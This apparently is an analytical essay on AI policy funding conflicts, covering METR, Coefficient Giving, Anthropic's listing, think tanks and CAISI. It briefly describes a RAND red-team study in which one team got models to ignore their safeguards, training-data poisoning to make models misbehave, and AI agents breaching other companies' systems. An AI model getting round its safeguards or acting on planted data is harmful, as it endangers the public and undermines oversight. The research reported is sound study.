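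The response soon shifted from what Coxon had said to who was backing him. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere, but described his resignation as part of an organised media strategy by a movement Coxon had belonged to before joining the laboratories. Two days later, Crozier (2026) made a related charge against organisations that warn about AI, in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

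Bass (2026), writing on the social network X, set out the financial argument in most detail. He said Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that these made up most of its portfolio. He argued that because Good Ventures pays for much of the AI safety world, METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did, so METR could not risk harming the company. He added that the same money paid for journalism about AI risk through the Tarbell Center, which funds reporting fellowships. He accused the donors of selling both the problem and the solution, and said Congress should investigate.

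### Where METR's money comes from

The first step in Bass's argument is sound. The Examiner had already reported the transfer of the shares, and a foundation with most of its wealth in one company does have an interest in that company. The connection to METR is much weaker. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. The funders it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation) and the British government's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The list includes pooled funds, which combine gifts from many donors, so some indirect funding is possible. But Pew and the British government do not depend on Anthropic's survival, and if METR's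 account of its income is right, Bass is wrong to say that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll".

Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends and tests models, would have been a better example for his argument. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more careful case against METR. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI and wants government regulators with legal powers, points out that METR accepts millions of dollars' worth of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR discloses the tokens and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It would have trouble testing models without access to them, but the companies that provide free access can also withdraw it.

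Gyges also suspected that $10 million had reached METR from Coefficient Giving through RAND, but admitted having no proof that this was the plan. METR and RAND share a project called Canary, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding for it. The Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a separate gift for Canary, dated September 2025, of $10 million over three years from Open Philanthropy to RAND. The entry does not show how much of this, if any, RAND passed on. Even the whole sum would have been modest beside the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

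The personal ties are easier to establish. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a centre with some of them. An older page, METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed that Karnofsky, then its unpaid adviser and a former head of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. According to Gyges, Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Three days after Coxon resigned, Benton (2026) announced a move in the other direction, from Anthropic to METR, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with connections this close.

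METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier appeal for funds, Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that the group was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it was willing to take money from individual laboratory employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now bans these gifts, which addresses part of the objection, but a donation policy can't do much about friendships and marriages.

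Gyges and Bass used many of the same facts to reach opposite conclusions. Bass saw METR as the beginning of a powerful regulatory regime that Anthropic would control. Gyges thought METR was far too weak to regulate anyone, since it had about 35 employees and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. Gyges feared that politicians would accept it as a substitute for real oversight.

Events that autumn gave Gyges's criticism more support. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were starting to receive employee-like access, and said evaluators need independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its highest-level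 conclusions. Anthropic did not need to give METR a grant to have this control over the report. A British parliamentary committee asked why the evidence had been redacted. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

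Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company, when announcing this arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. For anyone worried that a company can buy a favourable assessment, Accenture's contract is a more direct example than anything in METR's accounts.

### The "AI safety blob"

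On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) added a charge about free speech. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and its donation link carries the name of the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service. Much like Bass, the report described AI companies, donors, safety researchers and subsidised journalists as a system in which each makes the others more powerful. It then compared AI safety with the earlier effort to police disinformation on social media, which it said had given supposedly neutral experts control over political speech.

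The foundation's main example of someone who moved from one field to the other was Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to either banning or restoring Donald Trump's account, such as delaying posts by seven days. The foundation called these proposals a model of political censorship. In 2023 he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on grants for experiments in public participation in setting AI rules. That work concerned who should decide how AI systems behave, which people in either camp might ask, so it is weak grounds for counting him as part of an AI safety bloc.

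The charge against METR was partly that its chief executive had once advocated open borders, and partly that it worked with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Cruz had complained about private donors paying for government work, but this complaint was about government money, so it is hard to see what source of funding would have satisfied both critics.

In 2023 the people who objected to Open Philanthropy's influence included researchers who wanted more regulation of the AI systems already in use and thought the money was drawing attention to the wrong danger. By September 2026 that complaint had almost disappeared. Most of the accusers gave no priority to the systems already in use and treated the warnings as marketing for Anthropic or as a pretext for controlling speech. Researchers who worked on biased algorithms were no less exposed to the charge about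 speech than those who worked on extinction, as Cruz had already shown in 2024.

### Who spread the accusations

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) applied the same method to the accusers. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Three of these were calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety with the "woke left", and criticising METR. Each existed before Coxon resigned and spiked immediately afterwards.

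Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two political groups that oppose AI regulation, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype.

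Johnston's evidence supports the claim that people with a financial interest in light regulation amplified the backlash, but it is weaker evidence that they coordinated. He looked for accounts that were already pushing the story, so his collection can't show what share of all criticism came from industry. Criticism would probably have spiked after a resignation that millions of people read about, even if nobody had organised it. An accuser's funding also doesn't show whether the accusation is true. Johnston acknowledged that the safety side has well-funded groups too, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

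The sums on the industry side are large. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Innovation Council Action planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, with the approval of the Trump adviser David Sacks, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Brockman's donation fits poorly with one of the accusations Johnston recorded, that people who warn about AI are working to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

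Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that by October super PACs that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Politicians may now judge policy researchers' proposals by which of these committees supports them, even if the researchers never took a grant from Moskovitz.

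## Does a funder's name predict what a researcher concludes?

Critics of Horizon, METR and the rest mostly assume that taking a donor's money leads people to share the donor's views. The views often match, but money can produce a match in several ways. A funder can choose people who already agree with it, or get people to change their conclusions. It can also pay for some questions and not others, so that researchers who never alter a finding still work on what the funder cares about. Finally, its grants can keep some organisations open while others close.

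A funder can create a link between its grants and researchers' priorities just by choosing whom to support. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 30 of whom prioritize catastrophic risk. A funder with the same priority supports 20 of those 30 and 5 of the other 70. Then 80% of its 25 grantees share its priority, compared with about 13% (10 of 75) of the researchers it doesn't support. Knowing whether the funder supports a researcher is usually enough to guess their priorities correctly, even though nobody has changed their mind.

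A funder could also reach 80% by persuasion. If it picked 25 researchers at random, seven or eight would probably share its concern already, and it would have to persuade another 12 or 13. The list of grantees would look the same either way, so an investigator would need to know what the researchers thought before they got the money, or whether the number in the whole field who prioritize catastrophic risk had risen from 30 to about 42.

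### What company money has bought

The best-known count of technology companies' ties to academics, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), recorded researchers' funding and past jobs but not their conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had taken such money. Among professors with at least one recent paper on AI ethics or fairness, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, the figure for the ethics group rose to 32 of 33 (97%).

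The 97% is the less reliable figure, because one internship on a CV is enough to count as a tie, while ruling out every tie requires a complete record. The direct funding of 16 ethics professors was also unknown, and if none of them had company money, the 58% would fall to 39%. In the study's tables, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on AI of any kind had direct company funding, which is also 58%. So there is no sign that the companies favoured people who wrote about ethics over other AI researchers.

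Abdalla and Abdalla recorded payments and jobs, not what the professors concluded, and they acknowledge that they can't prove the companies meant to influence anyone. Their evidence that funding changed researchers' work is anecdotal. Leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were employees, and a university grantee has more freedom. They also cite academics who received industry money after publishing policy views the industry liked, and who then published more work with similar views without disclosing the funding. That looks more like companies funding people who already agreed with them than changing critics' minds.

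Think tanks have similar disputes. New America, a Washington think tank that took money from Google, split from Open Markets, a team that had criticised the company, in 2017. New America's managing editor told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that no funder had ever suggested withdrawing money over the team's work. Outsiders can't determine whether a funder influenced such a decision without seeing the private correspondence.

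### Which questions get money

There is better evidence that funders affect what researchers study. The American tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. As Abdalla and Abdalla recount, most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers who controlled it rejected proposals based on the premise that smoking was dangerous. A scientist could take a grant for basic cancer research, do the work honestly and still help the industry. Historians know this because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents, and there has been no comparable release for AI.

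*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had a tie to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties were undisclosed. Research with ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features, which a company would least like to change. This is a correlation, however, and companies may simply prefer to work with scientists who already study something else.

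Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas reached a similar conclusion about think tanks that work on nuclear weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) describes their research as documenting how funders shape foreign policy debate. In a passage that Responsible Statecraft later quoted, they wrote that the most generous funders have significant influence "by affecting which questions" get asked. Funders could influence an AI policy institute in the same way without anyone falsifying a result. A grant to study model evaluations produces reports on that subject and leaves staff less time to study welfare algorithms.

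Company money has also reached FAccT, the ethics camp's main conference. Google sponsored all three conferences that Abdalla and Abdalla checked, and Microsoft and Facebook sponsored two each. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that industry influence was one of participants' major worries about the conference. One wanted stricter funding disclosure and fewer corporate researchers on the organising committee, while others hoped industry could find a way to contribute. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites Young and colleagues, who blame corporate capture of FAccT for conflicts of interest in its peer review.

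None of this shows that sponsorship changed which papers FAccT accepted. Testing that would require comparing submissions, including rejected ones, from researchers with and without company ties. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) still found little research on how industry involvement affects academic conferences in any field.

### Which organisations survive

In the invented example, the funder left 75 researchers without support, 10 who give priority to catastrophic risk and 65 who don't. If 60% of each group (6 and 39 people) leave the field for lack of money, 55 researchers remain, and 24 of them share the funder's concern. The share of the field with that concern rises from 30% to 44%, again without anyone changing their mind.

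Something like this has probably happened in AI safety. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following July, OpenAI brought it in to help analyse an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether such organisations would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said Redwood "clearly would not". A funder has reason to think well of its own grants, but few other donors would have given that much for such work.

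Other groups have gone without Coefficient's money. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development. She accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A simpler explanation is that the foundation's staff think a pause campaign is a poor use of money. Either way, the campaign has fewer staff than it would with the funding, and officials hear less from it.

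A funder's refusals can also influence people who never apply. One participant in a discussion under *lukeprog's quick takes*, on an online forum for effective altruists, considered what would follow if Good Ventures, the main foundation behind Coefficient, would not fund right-of-centre policy work. The participant did not object to a donor following its values, but wanted such a large funder to be open about its refusals so that people could decide whether to enter the field. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, credits the foundation with admitting that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asking other donors to correct its blind spots.

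### Foundations on the ethics side

The ethics camp has its own large donors. In the United States they include the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder funds. In October 2025 these three and seven other philanthropies announced Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years to give people more say in how AI develops. In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society.

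The invented example also works with the labels reversed. A foundation that cares about biased hiring software will mostly support people who already study it, so its name will predict their priorities. Researchers who study influence have examined these foundations much less than companies. Abdalla and Abdalla counted only company money, so a professor who relied on Ford Foundation grants would appear in their tables as having no tie. They do mention one private donor, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who took advice on which academic AI ethicists his foundation should support.

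Some organisations, such as METR, have backers on both sides. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also funds METR, while Open Philanthropy gave RAND money for Canary, RAND's joint project with METR. Someone could therefore place METR in the ethics camp or the safety camp, depending on whether they looked only at Packard or only at Canary.

### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic's share price

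Coefficient depends on Anthropic's value mainly through Good Ventures, which pays for most of the grants that Coefficient recommends. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors gave just over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025. If Bass is right that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, a fall in their price would reduce what Coefficient can give away.

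*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion, and then slipped towards $1 trillion. A fall from $1.76 trillion to $1 trillion would be 43%. Bass estimated Good Ventures' stake at $7.7 billion, so a fall of that size would reduce its value by $3.3 billion, more than the $2 billion Coefficient was on track to give away in all of 2026.

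Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) said that much of the money Coefficient expected in future depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive, though it didn't name Anthropic. GiveWell recommends health charities, and the money pays for work such as childhood vaccinations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A grantmaker who wants nothing personally may therefore still have a conflict of interest. They may hope that Anthropic's shares hold up, because a law that sharply cut the company's value could also mean fewer vaccinations.

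Donations from Anthropic's staff are a second source of dependence. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Smith reported that Coefficient was a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, called independent scrutiny of advanced AI a "derivative" of the companies' valuations, meaning that its funding rises and falls with them.

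In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic listed, Williams (2026) argued that effective altruists had become too entangled with AI companies and too comfortable with machines taking charge of the future, and called on humanists to lead instead. The next day, in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected to the sudden wealth of Anthropic employees who belong to the movement or sympathise with it. Only part of Williams's case is about money, since anyone who welcomed a future run by machines would still welcome it if Good Ventures sold all its shares.

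The argument about money is more convincing as a prediction of which groups will grow than as an account of what safety researchers now think. Transformer expected Anthropic employees to give to nonprofits that run evaluations or write workable rules, and doubted that much would go to groups that want to stop development. But several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic before the listing, and METR has criticised the company publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a standards group, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

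### Disclosure, mixed funding, public money and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but many institutions still avoid it. Eighteen of the top 50 American think tanks reveal nothing about their funding, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* A 2017 LSE blog post argued that an institute confident of its independence should have no trouble naming its donors. Its counterexample was the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, whose contract with Bahrain, worth at least £25 million, became public only through a leak.

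A donor list helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't change who got the grant or which questions went unstudied. It also gives critics something to cite, as METR found after it disclosed its free tokens and its staff's friendships. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is too weak, and favour ending or severely cutting financial ties between companies and researchers. They acknowledge that this would be hard on anyone who needs a company's permission to study its systems, and suggest laws to force companies to give independent academics access.

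Mixed funding makes it easier for an institute to survive the loss of one donor. On Think Tanks' *The price of independence* recommends mixed funding, but also reports Pelopidas's objection that a long list of donors can hide a conflict of interest. In AI, donors who look separate may also depend on the same few companies. Good Ventures and Anthropic's employees both lose money if Anthropic's shares fall. The OpenAI Foundation, another big new funder, holds 26% of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. An institute with grants from all three would still be badly exposed to a slump in AI shares. A grant from Packard or Nuffield would do more to protect it.

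Public money avoids that exposure, but governments have their own priorities, and companies can lobby them. Tobacco companies once worked with American politicians to bar federal health funds from going to Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them. Berger complains that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. According to AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, Britain's Alignment Project is backed by governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy. Combining sources spreads the cost, but some of the money again comes from companies.

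Recusal works best for conflicts that come from personal ties. Under the conflict-of-interest policy that Open Philanthropy published before it became Coefficient, staff who investigate grants list their relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. The organization's lawyers then decide whether a person must disclose a tie to the other approvers, accept an independent reviewer or leave the decision to someone else. The policy defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their official duties. That covers a grant officer married to an executive at a grantee, but not a foundation whose main donor holds billions of dollars in one AI company. Every grant officer at such a foundation has the same conflict, so handing the decision to a colleague doesn't remove it, and the only direct remedy is for the donor to sell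 the shares.

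## Are national-security think tanks a third group?

Coefficient Giving has funded CSET and RAND, so sorting researchers by funder would put both in the safety camp. The foundation has also funded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). But all three institutions have research agendas that neither camp would have chosen. They mainly study how technology changes the power of states, and they write largely for defence and foreign-policy officials.

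### Opponents, supply chains and wargames

Security analysts start by asking who would gain from stealing or misusing an AI system, what those opponents can already do, and how much a particular defence would hinder them.

Their methods follow from this. Supply-chain analysis breaks a product into production steps and identifies who controls each one. CSET did this for semiconductors in 2021 and found that the United States and its allies dominated most of the specialised steps, which made export controls on chips look practical. Threat assessment estimates the intentions and abilities of possible attackers. In a wargame, participants work through an invented crisis while analysts record what they decide. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such exercises at RAND, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Defence planners have long used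 wargames, but the crisis in these was a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, a scenario typical of the safety camp.

CNAS has a similar mixture. Its staff write about military AI, chips and competition with China, but in 2024 Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers also published *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer on AI catastrophes for national-security readers. The primer traces the danger to new capabilities and technical safety problems, and also to the way organisations build AI into complex systems and the conditions in which companies develop it, both of which ethics researchers have long studied.

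### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

In January 2024 RAND published an experiment on one of the safety camp's main worries, that language models could help terrorists plan a biological attack. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) used red teaming, in which researchers play the attackers. They wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each to three teams of three people. One team could use only the internet. The other two each also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan.

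Four biologists and four security experts judged the 12 plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored biological and operational feasibility separately, met for two days to discuss their differences, and then gave final scores. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the two scores, so a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other. One team's plan scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. Its viability was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

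Plans written with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those written without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and the judges found none of the plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet help with planning such an attack, but they did not measure how far the models fell short.

The sample was only twelve plans, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The published t-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The choice of team members seemed to matter more than the models. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. A third extra team, skilled at getting models to ignore their safeguards, produced the best. Its chat logs showed that its biology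 score came from careful reading of academic papers. The judges also scored its plan without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The models' refusals also make the result harder to interpret. One model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers. The experiment therefore tested the models with their safeguards on, except where a team could get round them, and revealed little about what the models could have done without safeguards.

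### Later studies of AI and biology

Models have improved so much since 2023 that RAND's result can't be used to judge current ones. The largest laboratory trial since then is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Hong and colleagues randomly gave some of 153 novices access to language models and had everyone attempt real laboratory tasks. Access did not improve completion of the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished them that the trial provides little evidence about whether access has a modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues think video may be better than text at conveying tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually pick up by watching and doing.

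Brent and McKelvey (2025), both of RAND, consider that sort of reassurance dangerous. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They say that language models can put into words much of what such a project needs. Growing a pathogen may demand different skills from making an explosive. But volunteers in a trial are a poor stand-in for someone that determined, so the trial doesn't refute their argument.

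AI agents may also lower the expertise an attacker needs. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for RAND on biological tools that a malicious actor could misuse to design new weapons. The agents could take the first steps in using the tools. Lee and colleagues called for targeted tests of whether agents can produce designs, which is a harder task.

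RAND has applied the same idea to hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) studied uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a human attacker, and recommended that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models provide. Many safety researchers would support that rule, and so would a defence official unfamiliar with the safety camp.

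### Stolen models and recorded harms

RAND also studies the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

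This is conventional security work, organised around attackers and their resources, but it also serves the safety camp. An official may fear that China will steal a valuable model, while a safety researcher may fear that the thief will remove its safeguards. Both can support the same security measures. An ethics researcher who wants outsiders to examine the model may be less enthusiastic, because tight security can give a company a reason to refuse access.

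CSET's work on AI incidents falls outside both a security agenda and the safety camp's usual one. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase, proposes a standard way to decide whether AI has harmed someone. An analyst has to identify who or what was harmed, what the harm was, which AI system was involved, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The framework covers tangible harms such as injury and financial loss, and intangible ones such as discrimination and privacy violations. Many entries in the incident databases that such a framework helps organise involve no foreign adversary.

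Hoffmann returned to the subject in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), which sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Three of her six mechanisms are intentional: people build a system to do harm, misuse one built for something else, or attack one. The other three are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from the way an organisation uses a system. Simple, specialised systems can cause harm in all six ways, so a government that tested only the most advanced models would miss much of it. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe drew a similar lesson from the Uber crash and IBM's cancer adviser.

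### A security wing of the safety camp?

Critics could still describe these think tanks as the security wing of the safety camp. They share a funder with many safety groups, and Jason Matheny went from CSET to the White House and then to RAND. Matsakis reported, citing an unnamed source, that CNAS had been coordinating with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose money came from a think tank linked to effective altruism. Biological weapons, stolen model weights and loss of control are all priorities for the safety camp.

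Shared topics are the weakest part of this case. Governments worried about biological weapons long before effective altruism existed, and loss of control has become an ordinary subject for Washington think tanks. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute, raised it in the title of *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* In November the Foundation for American Innovation renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond explained in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that AI which automates its own research had become "an urgent question of national readiness".

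RAND's 2024 experiment also counts against the idea that these think tanks are a wing of AI safety. RAND had Open Philanthropy funding when it published a null result on a danger that the foundation took very seriously. A single result can't establish independence, and RAND's later publications have been more alarming, but honest researchers would also have become more alarmed as the models improved.

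RAND's research on biological risks and the security of model weights would fit in the safety camp, and CSET's catalogue of harms would fit in the ethics camp. A study of Chinese military procurement fits in neither camp. The think tanks are a third group in their audience and many of their methods, but they don't have a separate set of concerns. Their priorities are easier to distinguish from the safety camp's when security and safety call for different decisions.

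### Racing China or slowing down

The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says America is in a race for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and adds, "We intend to win it." If winning is the goal, an American pause helps China. Safety researchers who doubt that anyone could control such a system see little value in building one first.

The two goals are compatible for a while. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Better protection of model weights helps preserve that lead, which safety researchers and officials mainly concerned with military advantage both want. They disagree about how to use it. A safety researcher might use six of the nine months to test the next model before anyone trains a stronger one, while an official would want to keep the full nine-month lead.

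Analysts can go a long time without choosing whether a country should restrain self-improving AI or use it before its rivals do, because a recommendation to test models and guard their weights is useful in either case. Helen Toner came closer to choosing in her answer to Senator Hawley. Hammond's phrase "national readiness" could mean preparing for either.

### AI Now on military use

Researchers in the ethics camp object instead that security analysts worry more about what enemies might do with AI than about what their own armed forces already do with it. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute argued in *Foundation Models and the Covert Proliferation of Military Intelligence, Surveillance, and Targeting* (2024) that policymakers' focus on hypothetical AI-made biological, chemical and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from models that help armies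 gather intelligence and choose targets, where an error can kill civilians.

Part of their argument is about security in the ordinary sense. Developers train commercial models on enormous amounts of internet text, including personal data that can help an army or its enemies track people. Adversaries can also plant material in that text to make a model misbehave later. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore wanted both military systems and personal data kept separate from commercial models. A defence official could accept the point about tampering and still use AI to choose targets.

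Khlaaf, a safety engineer by training, and West took the criticism further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers who build nuclear plants must meet strict limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West argued that AI companies had replaced such limits with looser ideas of safety, and that talk of an arms race made the change easier to defend. Their argument conflicts with both the safety camp's vocabulary and the security analysts' main premise.

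Their complaint about attention is largely fair. RAND's 2024 experiment was about attackers outside government, and an institution that advises the Pentagon will find it easier to question whether a weapon works than whether anyone should use it. The contrast between hypothetical and real dangers is less convincing now. By early August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Those were hacking incidents, so they don't settle the argument about biological weapons.

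### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, and made it the AI industry's main contact in government.

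CAISI's new task list kept part of the safety agenda. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors in foreign ones, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list does not mention discrimination or name loss of control. Officials can cite the word "demonstrable" to set aside dangers that nobody has yet observed.

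People immediately disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the institute as keeping its core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose co-founder, Matsakis reported, had earlier helped start an effective altruism student group at Harvard. Both had a point, because people worried about engineered viruses kept most of what they wanted from the institute, but the new list left out concerns such as biased hiring software.

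CAISI continued to test models after "safety" was dropped from its name. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which avoids the problem RAND's teams had with refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this work as a turn towards safety and cited a spokesperson who said that the earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms.

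The public soon saw less of that work. The administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, Rozen reported that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but an official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Some of this secrecy has security reasons, since a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help a hacker decide which model to use. But it also means that outside researchers in both camps cannot check the government's conclusions.

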